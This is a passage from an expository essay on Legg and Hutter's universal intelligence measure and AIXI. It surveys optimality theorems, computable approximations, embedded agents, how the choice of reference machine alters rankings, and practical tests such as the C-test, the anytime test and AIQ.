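Acting is also much harder than predicting. A predictor that uses the universal prior on a rule-governed sequence of binary digits makes at most about as many mistakes as there are bits in the shortest program for the sequence. But if only one action in a million earns a reward and there are no hints about which, Hutter shows that any agent may need nearly a million attempts to find it. Specifying the right action takes only about 20 bits, but each failed attempt rules out just one action.

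Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike later proved that every agent is Pareto optimal, which makes this a very weak property. If a rival acts differently from an agent at some point, some computable environment leads them both to that point, then gives full reward forever for the agent's action and nothing for the rival's. No rival can therefore match the agent in every environment, even if the agent only ever repeats one action.

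Another of Hutter's theorems is more informative, but it applies only to classes of environments for which some single policy eventually earns close to the best possible average reward in every member. An agent built like AIXI, but with a mixture restricted to such a class, will then do so too. Suitable classes include prediction problems and repeated games, but not the class of all computable environments, because it contains pairs like the left-right one. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that AIXI itself converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent could, which is a broader claim than the theorem. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) more precisely attributes the property to "a variant".

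Laurent Orseau proved that in some computable environments, AIXI's performance never converges to the best possible, however long it runs. Leike attributes this to a lack of exploration. AIXI tries an unfamiliar action only when the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss, and its starting weights can keep it from ever doing so.

Leike proved that an agent based on Thompson sampling does converge. It picks an environment at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. The agent is compared with the best policy from wherever it has ended up, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal. AIXI lacks even this guarantee of convergence, although the Thompson sampling agent cannot have a higher Υ than AIXI.

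Hutter suggests that we could instead regard AIXI as optimal by construction. Statisticians treat slot machines with unknown odds similarly when they assume a starting distribution over the odds and call the strategy with the highest expected winnings optimal. This position is consistent, but it makes AIXI only as good as its weights, and Leike showed that a badly chosen reference machine can make it behave terribly.

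AIXI also needs a last round, or some other limit on how much the future counts. Hutter imagines an agent that can earn l days of paid holiday by first working √l days without pay. With a lifetime of 110 days, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. If its life never ends, working longer always earns a longer holiday, so the agent works forever and its total reward is zero.

Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward does not guarantee that a best policy exists. For example, an environment could give a single reward of 1 − 1/k to an agent that stops in round k. Waiting one more round always earns more, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is best. Legg and Hutter write the highest possible Υ as a maximum, which assumes that some agent attains it in the full mixture of environments. That assumption is safe if there is a fixed last round or an explicit discount.

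### From AIXI to programs that can run

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out the weights of all environments. Even if the weights were known, the planning would be impractical. With two actions and two possible responses in each round, looking 50 rounds ahead means considering about 10^30 possible futures.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a program could keep revising its guess until it settled on the right action, even if nobody could tell when it had settled. Leike proved that AIXI is not limit-computable. However, there are limit-computable agents whose expected reward is arbitrarily close to AIXI's, so the correction matters more for the theory than for achieving a near-maximal score.

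Hutter proposed a computable version called AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps per round. It searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its reward, and in each round it follows the verified program with the highest estimate. The running time is on the order of t × 2^l, so raising l by one bit doubles it. Leike calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated". He would simply cap the computation of a limit-computable approximation, which, unlike AIXItl, converges to AIXI as the cap rises.

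In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published MC-AIXI-CTW, a more practical approximation of AIXI. According to Leike, it approximates the best policy for a much smaller class of environments, those that a context tree can describe. A context tree predicts the next symbol from the last few. Context-tree weighting (CTW) is a data-compression technique that averages efficiently over many such trees. The program plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of examining them all and concentrates on the actions that look most promising. It keeps AIXI's three steps but loses most of its generality, because a context tree misses any pattern that depends on events too far back. *From AGI to ASI* cites this work as progress but concedes that the theory of AIXI has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

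More recent work replaces some of AIXI's planning with prediction. That planning takes a lot of computation because AIXI must find the best action for every situation that might arise later. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions instead. It keeps a mixture over policies as well as one over environments, and updates both. In each round, it estimates how much reward each action would bring if it then behaved as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate. If that action is better than the predicted one, the predictions can adjust and the improvements can accumulate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people also make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

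According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Self-AIXI's value converges to AIXI's under suitable assumptions, but the agent still has to explore enough to learn how its environment works.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that predicts future reward without modelling the environment. It adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps and rounds the total down to one of M levels. With ten levels, for example, a total of 0.47 counts as 0.4. Using more levels reduces the rounding error.

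*From AGI to ASI* concludes that the predictor could in principle do most of AIXI's work. It takes this as some theoretical support for training a large model to predict data and then adding planning on top, but calls the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. That caution seems right, because a theorem about an ideal predictor doesn't show how good a finite one would have to be.

### Agents inside their environment

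*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. No environment in AIXI's mixture can alter how AIXI chooses its actions. The environments also can't contain another AIXI, because they are all computable and AIXI is not.

Υ does not penalise these gaps, because it tests agents only in computable environments and treats each agent as separate from its environment. But a real machine runs on hardware that people can damage or reprogram. An agent can therefore get the highest possible score and still fail to account for important facts about its own position in the world.

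The most direct repair is to apply the universal prior to the whole history, actions included, so that a single program has to account for both the agent and its surroundings. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI and prove that its predictions can fail even when the environment only repeats each of the agent's actions, 0 or 1, back to it. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain of this rule.

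These sequences are incomputable, and the proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence itself. They also show that rescaling the prior's probabilities to add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic computable environment. It is an open question whether anything similar works for environments that involve chance.

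Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, instead gave the machines access to an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A "reflective" oracle can answer questions about machines that use the same oracle, so the agent now belongs to the class of things it can model. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, partly because a program can approximate such an oracle in the limit. But they consider it a serious weakness that this version still assumes unlimited computation, which makes it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. Reflective oracles also help Self-AIXI, which needs a class of policies that includes an optimal one.

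*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines reflective oracles with self-prediction. Its agents predict a "universe" made up of the environment and their own actions, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

Suppose two identical agents play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If each agent treats the other's choice as fixed, defecting always scores higher, so both defect and get 1. If each agent predicts that its copy will make the same choice, it compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the universal prior already favours this second way of reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with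 two different agents.

Such agents provably converge to an equilibrium in which each one's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs, if those beliefs always gave some weight to the true universe. This does not guarantee cooperation, since the beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agents never take.

Υ doesn't reward this kind of cooperation. It compares agents in fixed environments, so the other player's program is the same whichever agent is being tested. Defecting earns more against any fixed opponent in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so an agent that cooperates with its copy scores lower in that environment than a defector would, even though two cooperators do better than two defectors.

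## How the weighting of environments decides the ranking

The No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997, is a standard objection to claims of general-purpose intelligence. As stated in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019), all optimization algorithms perform the same "when uniformly averaged over all possible cost functions". A cost function assigns a score to every candidate solution, and a uniform average counts every function equally. If no method beats any other on average, a universal measure of intelligence seems to have no differences to detect.

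A small prediction game works the same way. A player sees the first digit of one of the eight possible sequences of three binary digits, then predicts the second and third in turn. One player always predicts that the previous digit will repeat, and another always predicts that it will change. Over the eight sequences, both average one correct prediction out of two. So does any other method, because after any opening, half of the remaining sequences continue with 0 and half with 1.

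Unequal weights break the tie. If 000 and 111 have a weight of 1/4 each and the other six sequences 1/12 each, the first player averages 1.33 correct predictions and the second 0.67. If the extra weight goes to 010 and 101 instead, the first player averages 0.67 and the second 1.33.

Legg and Hutter reply that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to Υ because their average is not uniform. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related reply, that intelligence only has to suit the problems found in worlds with regularities. Both replies are correct, but if all methods tie under equal weights, any lead that one method has over another comes entirely from giving some environments more weight than others.

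The original theorem assumes that an algorithm never tries the same thing twice, so it doesn't apply directly to agents. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a version that does. His environments have a finite number of internal states and never return to an earlier one, and those with the same number of states have equal weight. Every agent then scores exactly the average of the possible rewards, which is 1/2 if the rewards are 0 and 1. This is because each environment that gives 1 for a certain action in a certain state has a twin that gives 0 there and is otherwise identical. An agent is equally likely to reach that point in either twin, so its expected reward there is 1/2, and the same is true of every other step.

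Hibbard defends the no-return condition as realistic, since the second law of thermodynamics seems to prevent the physical universe from repeating a state. The equal weighting is unrealistic, because under it an environment's past gives no information about its future. He concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. However, many weightings meet this requirement, and they rank agents differently.

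### Reversing the order of two agents

In the earlier example, the shortest programs for the three environments were 2, 3 and 5 bits long, and the generalist beat the specialist by about 0.216 to 0.069. Suppose that on a different reference machine, the shortest programs for the same environments are 5, 3 and 1 bits long.

| Old complexity | New complexity | New weight | Specialist's value | Weighted | Generalist's value | Weighted |
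|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.003125 | 0.6 | 0.01875 |
| 3 bits | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 5 bits | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 1.2 | about 0.516 | 1.2 | about 0.131 |

The specialist now scores almost four times as high as the generalist, although both agents behave exactly as before and so do the environments.

The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity doesn't prevent this. It guarantees that a change of machine alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, and here the largest change is only 4 bits. But each bit added to an environment's complexity halves its weight, and each bit removed doubles it. The third environment's complexity fell by 4 bits, which multiplied its weight by 16, while the first's rose by 3 bits, which divided its weight by 8.

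If no environment's complexity rises by more than a bits or falls by more than b, the leading agent's score shrinks by at most a factor of 2^a and its rival's grows by at most a factor of 2^b. The leader is certain to stay ahead only if its score was more than 2^(a+b) times the rival's. In the example, that threshold is 2^7, or 128, and the generalist was ahead by a factor of three, so its lead was not guaranteed. With translators of 100 bits in each direction, the threshold would be 2^200, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless.

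The theorem is much more useful for prediction than for Υ. In prediction, complexity limits the number of mistakes, so a different machine adds at most a fixed number, which hardly matters over a long sequence. Υ has no comparable long run in which the difference fades, because most of the weight may lie on a few environments so simple that a few bits more or less greatly change the result. An agent can also lose all its future reward through one early mistake, as in the left-right example.

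### A score that follows one environment

Hibbard showed that changing the reference machine can give any environment we choose far more weight than all the others. We can pick an environment, such as chess against a fixed opponent, and build a reference machine on which the one-bit program "1" describes it. Programs that begin with one to ten zeros followed by a 1 do nothing. If a program begins with eleven zeros, an ordinary universal machine runs whatever follows them.

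This machine can still run every program, so it is universal. But chess has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have a weight of less than 1/1000. An agent's score is half its value at chess plus less than 0.001, so if two agents' values at chess differ by 0.002 or more, the better chess player ranks higher. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter expected to score very low, would come close to the top. Adding more zeros makes the combined weight of the other environments as small as we like.

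Translating a program from the ordinary machine adds just eleven bits, one for each zero. This machine would therefore satisfy a rule that the reference machine must be able to imitate an ordinary one using few extra bits.

A single deterministic environment is a poor measure of intelligence, however rich it is. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* proves that for every deterministic agent in such an environment, another agent can collect the same total reward by replaying a fixed list of actions and ignoring all its observations and rewards. If chess against a deterministic opponent has almost all the weight, a chess player and an agent that merely replays the player's moves get almost the same score.

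Hibbard also doubts that short programs should have the most weight. Occam's razor favours short programs as solutions to a problem, but the programs in Υ are the problems the agent must solve, and longer ones tend to be harder. He concedes that weight can't keep increasing with length, since the weights must eventually shrink towards zero. On any machine, a finite number of environments therefore determines all but a tiny part of the score.

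### Priors that mislead AIXI

AIXI uses the same weights to choose its actions, so a bad reference machine can spoil its behaviour as well as its score. Leike and Hutter constructed two priors that have this effect.

The "indifference prior" is for an agent with a lifetime of m rounds. Suppose its actions are 0 and 1. Every program on the new machine starts with m extra digits, one for each round, and the machine swaps the agent's two actions in any round whose digit is 1. Each program that rewards action 0 in the first round is therefore matched by an equally long one that rewards action 1. The advantages cancel out, so expected reward no longer depends on what the agent does and every policy is optimal. Hibbard had wondered whether some machine could give all agents practically the same score, and saw that this would be possible if the measure added up programs rather than environments,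 as Leike and Hutter's proof does. Leike and Hutter regard the machine as unnatural, partly because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and a longer lifetime would need a different machine.

The "dogmatic prior" is more troubling because it doesn't need a finite lifetime. It can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as "always press left". Leike and Hutter add an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture as long as the agent presses left, but never gives reward again once it presses anything else. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and scale the usual mixture down to a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

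While AIXI presses left, the threat and the usual mixture make the same predictions, so AIXI never sees evidence against the threat. With ε = 0.01, it remains about 99% sure that pressing right would end all reward. Pressing right therefore has an expected value below 0.01, even if it would otherwise earn the maximum of 1. AIXI keeps pressing left as long as the usual mixture predicts a value above 0.01 from doing so.

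Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets only every third digit right earns an average of 1/3 per digit. Under the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI adopts this policy and does worse than an agent that guesses by tossing a coin. If AIXI maximizes only its next reward, it predicts well again, because the possible loss of later rewards no longer affects its choice.

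Whatever machine we use to define Υ, an AIXI built on some other machine can score as close as we like to the lowest score any agent can get. We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the weights. Suppose an environment with a weight of 0.999 gives no reward to an agent whose first action is the one AIXI takes, and full reward forever to any other agent. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores almost as well as the best agent.

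Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of reference machine. Pareto optimality needs no weights, but it can't replace them for ranking agents, because every agent is Pareto optimal. Using a narrower class of environments doesn't obviously help, because the environments in their proof need only finitely many states.

BayesExp, an agent with extra exploration built in, meets one demanding criterion on every machine. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero in every computable environment. To achieve this, it has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, which is a strange thing to require of an intelligent agent.

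These theorems show that bad machines exist, but not that any ordinary programming language is one. Rankings might be fairly stable across the languages people actually use. Legg and Hutter thought the order of their simplest agents was not very sensitive to "natural" choices of machine, but they had no definition of a natural machine, so the claim is hard to test.

### Attempts to choose better weights

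Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter describe his approach as a search for a stationary distribution. One machine turns into another with a probability that depends on the length of the translator between them. A stationary distribution would assign each machine a probability that this process leaves unchanged. Machines with high probabilities could then count as natural, but no such distribution exists.

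We might instead accept only machines with short translators to and from some trusted machine, but we would first need a trusted machine. The limit would also exclude fewer dogmatic machines than we might hope. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 can run ordinary programs with 7 extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy that the dogmatic machine enforces, so a length limit is better at excluding machines that enforce complex policies than those that enforce simple ones such as "always press left".

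Hibbard would give up some generality. He proposes writing environments in an ordinary programming language, with lower and upper limits on program length. The lower limit stops a few very short programs from getting most of the weight, and the upper limit leaves a finite number of environments, so complex ones can have as much weight as simple ones or more. Actions and observations would be numbers, as in most descriptions of the physical world, so that agents could learn from situations that are similar but not identical. This weighting explicitly favours worlds like ours. Legg and Veness also had to choose a particular language when they built AIQ, their practical test.

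Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine might be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. If Υ were defined using a machine on which chess environments have short programs, it would measure chess intelligence. That is a reasonable use for Hibbard's construction, but it turns Υ into a family of measures, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure.

Alexander and Hutter propose using a symmetric machine, on which an agent that ignores its rewards scores 0. To build one, they take an existing machine and require each program to begin with a keyword, POS or NEG. POS runs the program as usual, and NEG runs it with its rewards reversed. With a suitable encoding, this works for any universal machine, so requiring symmetry doesn't determine which machine to start from.

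Symmetry does remove some bias. If we make the chess machine symmetric, chess and reversed chess each have a weight of 1/4, and Deep Blue's score drops to 0 because it plays to win in both. An agent that learned from its rewards whether to win or lose could still score near the top, even if it could only play chess.

Alexander and Hutter also show how to make a machine for which the names of the actions don't matter, so that "always press left" and "always press right" score the same. This may not prevent dogmatism, because an agent that has pressed left and received a reward can rule out the threat against pressing left but not the equally weighted threat against pressing right. It may therefore never stop pressing left.

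Under a symmetric weighting, an agent that reliably collects punishments has a negative score. It may still be capable, just as somebody who gets every question wrong in a true-or-false test presumably knows the answers. Alexander and Hutter therefore treat the score's absolute value as an equally valid measure, one that captures the ability to push rewards to either extreme.

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander removes numerical weights and treats environments as voters. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with finitely many voters, any voting rule that meets two modest conditions lets a single voter decide every result. With infinitely many voters, other rules also meet the conditions, and each corresponds to a mathematical object called a free ultrafilter.

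An ultrafilter is a list of winning coalitions of environments. For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all other environments is on the list. Any set that contains a winning coalition is also a winning coalition, and so is the overlap of two winning coalitions. The ultrafilter is free if no single environment is a winning coalition. One agent counts as more intelligent than another if the environments in which it earns more reward form a winning coalition.

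The method ignores the size of each victory, which gives it some tidy properties. For example, suppose agent A beats A′ and agent B beats B′. One team acts like A if its first observation is an even number and like B if it is odd. A second team combines A′ and B′ in the same way. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* proves that the first team always beats the second.

An ordinary average can give the opposite result. Suppose even and odd environments have equal weight, A earns 0.4 in the even ones and 1 in the odd ones, and B does the reverse. Both average 0.7 and beat rivals that earn 0.5 everywhere. But the team uses A in the even environments and B in the odd ones, so it earns only 0.4 and loses to the rivals' team, which earns 0.5.

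Ultrafilters also remove the bias towards simple environments, but they go too far. Under a free ultrafilter, success in any finite set of environments has no effect on the ranking. That includes success in every environment with a complexity of up to 100 bits, or even a trillion, because there are only finitely many of these.

Alexander's method replaces the choice of weights with a choice of ultrafilter, and the ranking still depends on that choice. For example, each ultrafilter treats either the environments with an even first observation or those with an odd one as decisive. An agent that is excellent in the first group and hopeless in the second will therefore beat its opposite under some free ultrafilters and lose under others. Logicians have proved that nobody can exhibit a concrete example of a free ultrafilter, so the method can't be used to compare two actual agents. Alexander offers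 it as a source of theorems and of questions to ask about other measures, which seems the right use for it.

Another approach keeps the universal prior but first updates it on a large body of shared data. Suppose a change of machine lowers an environment's weight relative to a rival's by 20 bits, a factor of about a million. If the environment correctly predicts each binary digit in the data while the rival gives even odds, its relative weight doubles with every digit, so 20 digits restore it. Billions of digits could offset the change even if translating between the machines took a very long program.

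Shared data reduces the effect of the choice of machine only where the competing environments predict different data. The dogmatic environment makes the same predictions as the usual mixture for everything an obedient agent sees, so more data from obedient agents leaves its weight unchanged. Data on what happens to agents that disobey would help, but someone could still choose a machine that favours an environment that reproduces the entire record and starts punishing disobedience afterwards. Shared data is therefore better protection against an unlucky choice of machine than against a deliberately bad one. It also ties the measure to the world that produced the data, much as some definitions of superintelligence count only tasks of human interest.

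### Doubts about Occam's razor

All the repairs except the ultrafilters and Hibbard's finite model still favor short programs, so Dominitz and Manski's doubt about Occam's razor still applies to them. Specifying a reference machine answers the complaint that "simplicity" is vague, but Leike and Hutter's results show how much the ranking then depends on which machine is chosen.

Dominitz and Manski prefer decision theory, in which a decision maker lists the possible states of the world and then takes two steps. The first, which almost everyone accepts, is to discard any option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The second is to choose among the remaining options, and Dominitz and Manski argue that there is no single best way to do this. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare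 and uninteresting".

Universal intelligence is an extreme case of this problem. The first step is the same as testing for Pareto optimality, and every agent passes that test when the states are all computable environments. The first step therefore discards no agents, and the weights alone determine the ranking.

Rules that don't weight environments also fail to rank agents in so large a class. If we judge each agent by its worst result, all agents tie at zero, because some environment never gives any reward. Judging them by their largest shortfall from the best possible result also produces a tie. For any agent, there is some long password that it is very unlikely to enter, and an environment that rewards only that password, so every agent's worst shortfall is as close to 1 as we like.

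More data may not settle which weights are right either. Dominitz and Manski focus mainly on identification problems, which a larger sample of the same kind can't solve. For example, nobody observes how a patient who received treatment B would have done on treatment A, however many patients there are. AIXI under a dogmatic prior has the same problem, since it never sees the result of the action it avoids.

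Dominitz and Manski ask why a scientist should settle on one hypothesis when several fit the evidence, instead of reporting the whole range of predictions. One could treat Υ the same way and report each agent's scores on several plausible machines. There would then be no fixed order between the generalist and the specialist, because each scores higher on one of the two machines in the example. Some agents might outscore others on every machine in a reasonable selection, but if two agents ever act differently in a situation that both can reach, each will outscore the other on some machine.

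## Tests built from the formula and what they measured

Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's formula as it stands, so a practical test needs a computable measure of complexity, a finite sample of environments and a time limit. The formula doesn't determine these choices, so a surprising result may come from a flaw in the formula or in the sample.

Several test designers have replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a variant that the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in 1973. Levin's measure, Kt, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

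Kt(x) = the smallest l(p) + log₂ t(p) for which U(p) = x,

where t(p) is the number of steps that program p takes. Suppose a 10-bit program produces x in 4,096 steps and a 14-bit program produces it in 16. The first has a total of 10 + 12 = 22 and the second 14 + 4 = 18, so the longer program wins. Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once we have found a program with a total of 18, no program longer than 18 bits or slower than 2^18 steps can beat it, and a computer can check all the others.

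Kt can also be read as a measure of difficulty. Levin described a search that runs all programs side by side and gives the shorter ones more time. It finds a program of length l that runs for t steps within about 2^l × t steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is l + log₂ t. A Kt of 18 therefore means a search of up to about 260,000 steps, and each additional bit doubles that limit.

### The C-test

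José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test in 1998, seven years before Legg and Hutter's first paper on their measure. Its items are letter series like those in IQ tests, but a computer generates them and rates their difficulty. It does this by going through the short programs of a very simple imaginary machine, which has three registers that each hold one letter and an alphabet in which a follows z. The difficulty of a series depends on the program that produces it with the smallest combination of length and running time.

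Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give three examples:

| Kt complexity | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The first series moves forward three letters at a time. The second alternates between a series that goes back one letter at a time (a, z, y, x) and one that goes forward two at a time (a, c, e, g).

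An item also has to be "unquestionable": no rule of similar complexity may fit the letters shown and continue them differently. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives a, b, b, c, c as a series that fails this requirement. "Write the nth letter n times" predicts another c, but "write a once and every later letter twice" predicts d, and neither rule is clearly simpler. The requirement addresses the common complaint that any continuation of a series can be justified by some rule. It also makes the answer less sensitive to the choice of reference machine, since a small change in complexities won't make a competing rule the simplest.

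Grading items this way takes a lot of computation. Legg and Veness report that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs.

People's results on the C-test correlated highly with their results on a conventional IQ test. This is encouraging, but the two tests have much the same format, so it mainly shows that series graded by a theory give similar results to series graded by experience. Hernández-Orallo had also planned to give the test to machines. Other researchers then found that fairly simple programs could do well on some ordinary IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this as confirmation that the C-test covers only part of intelligence at best.

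C-test items do not respond to the examinee, who never has to plan or decide whether to try something unfamiliar. Legg and Veness consider the test incomplete for that reason. Υ would not have this gap, because its environments respond to what the agent does. Legg and Hutter had paired the C-test with passive environments and universal intelligence with active ones in a small table. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe redrew the table with separate columns for definitions and tests, and put a question mark in place of a test for active environments.

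### The anytime test

Their own proposal was the "anytime" test. They wanted it to work for examinees of any ability and speed, and to give a rough score whenever the tester stopped it, becoming more accurate the longer it ran. In one of their examples, a ball appears in one of three cells, and a chimpanzee earns a banana by pressing the matching button. The same task could be given to a child or a computer program with a different display and reward.

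Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had several reasons for not sampling environments according to Υ's weights. One was that most of a twenty-minute test would go to trivial tasks. If there were one environment for each complexity from 1 bit upwards, half of all draws would pick the 1-bit environment, and only about one in a thousand would pick anything above 10 bits. They therefore gave complex environments more influence than Υ does, and made the test adapt to the examinee's level.

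They also restricted which environments qualify. An environment has to respond promptly, because a test can't wait a week for a program to finish computing. It has to be balanced, so that acting at random earns an average reward of zero. And the agent's actions must always be able to affect its later rewards. These restrictions make every part of the test informative and let the tester add up scores from different environments sensibly.

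The last restriction excludes all environments with permanent traps, including the left-right environments in which AIXI's first move decides everything. Υ includes such environments, and the real world contains some, so a high score on the anytime test is no evidence that an agent is careful about irreversible mistakes.

Kt counts the steps that an environment needs to run, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also consider how long the agent takes to act, which Υ ignores. They offer four versions of the test, which differ in whether they account for the agent's speed and whether they include the anytime feature. These changes are sensible for a test, but together they amount to a new formula, so Υ and the anytime score could rank two agents in opposite orders even if the approximation had no error.

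### Twenty people against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave people and a machine a simplified test based on the formula. The machine ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward for each action in each situation and adjusts its estimates after every step. The people were 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department.

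Each exercise takes place on a small network of cells. Two characters called Good and Evil move from cell to cell, each repeating a fixed pattern, and leave rewards and punishments behind them. The player sees the whole network but doesn't know which character is which. To do well, a player has to work that out, learn the pattern and follow Good. The seven exercises ranged from 3 cells and 20 steps to 9 cells and 80 steps, with 350 steps in total. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues chose neutral symbols for the characters, so that people couldn't identify Evil by a symbol such as a skull and crossbones.

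On a scale from −1 to 1, Q-learning averaged 0.259 (standard deviation 0.122) and the people averaged 0.237 (standard deviation 0.150). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506), and adding cells made no significant difference either. Rewards did fall as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the characters' pattern of moves with a standard file-compression method and measuring the compressed length.

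Some conditions favoured the algorithm. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tried 400 combinations of its settings on random environments of this kind and kept the best. They also restarted it for every exercise, whereas people carried over what they remembered, including habits that no longer helped. With only twenty people, failing to find a difference between two groups also doesn't show that they are equal.

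Even so, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that their test was probably not general enough, because they did not regard Q-learning as very intelligent. On this view, a test misses most of what people can do if they do no better on it than a simple table of estimates. That is a fair way to judge a test, but it means the experimenters already knew which ranking they wanted. A defender of Υ could reply that Legg and Hutter never promised that people would beat simple learning algorithms, and that people's advantages may lie in tasks to which Υ gives little weight.

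The experiment doesn't show which reading is right, because its exercises weren't a fair sample of Υ's environments. Random choices, rather than programs in a universal language, generated the networks and patterns. Legg and Veness suspect that this explains the result, since algorithms are better suited than people to simple random patterns. So the near-tie is evidence against using seven small puzzles as a universal scale, but hardly evidence about the formula. It does undermine the assumption that a test that ranks people and machines sensibly within each group will also sensibly rank people against machines.

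Ruge (2018) got a different result on another small task, with four stimuli and four possible responses, where 85 people learned more efficiently than Q-learning. The Valencia group behind the 2011 experiment turned to environments containing other agents. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) put several learning algorithms into contests and joint tasks with agents of varying ability to find out how one might test social intelligence.

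### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness stayed much closer to the formula. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), uses a tiny programming language called BF as its reference machine. BF has eight symbols, which move a pointer left or right along a tape, add or subtract 1 at the current position, read, write, and open and close a loop. It suits the test because random strings of its symbols make valid programs. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so environments could involve chance.

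To sample an environment, the test generates a program by picking symbols at random until it picks the one that marks the program's end. Each extra bit halves the chance of producing a particular program, so the sampling weights environments roughly as Υ does, without anyone having to compute their complexity. The weights differ slightly from Υ's because an environment that many programs describe comes up more often than its shortest program alone would imply. In every round, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. An agent's AIQ is its average result over the sample.

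Some programs never finish, so the test allows 1,000 steps of computation per round and discards any program that needs more. About 90% of programs stay within this limit. The test also discards programs that lack either an instruction to read or an instruction to write.

The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores 0. Alexander and Hutter later built the same device into their symmetric machine. The sampler can run each program both ways, which makes the estimate more precise because lucky and unlucky versions partly cancel out. Legg and Veness also directed the sampler towards the programs on which results varied most, and corrected the average for this. Nearly 40% of valid random programs had ten symbols or fewer, and the shortest produced dull environments. The sampler spent more of its time on programs of 20 to 40 symbols.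 When programs reached about 30 symbols, Legg and Veness often couldn't work out what the environment was doing.

They tested six agents, mostly on 10,000 sampled programs, with trials of up to 100,000 rounds. From lowest to highest score, the order in the longest trials was:

- Random, which scored 0 as expected
- Freq, which tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations
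- Q(0), the basic form of Q-learning
- Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier actions
- HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate
- MC-AIXI, the approximation of AIXI that Veness and colleagues had built

Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter trials the learning agents' scores dropped, and the order stayed the same except that MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because it learns too slowly. They tried to modify it to do as well in short trials but failed. So trial length, which the formula does not specify, affects which agent ranks as the most intelligent.

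MC-AIXI has two settings that allowed a further check. One controls how many possible futures it samples before acting, and increasing it consistently raised the score. The other controls how far back it can look when making predictions. Gains from increasing this setting seemed to level off at a depth of 8, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure. These trials lasted 50,000 rounds, and a longer memory might have helped in longer trials.

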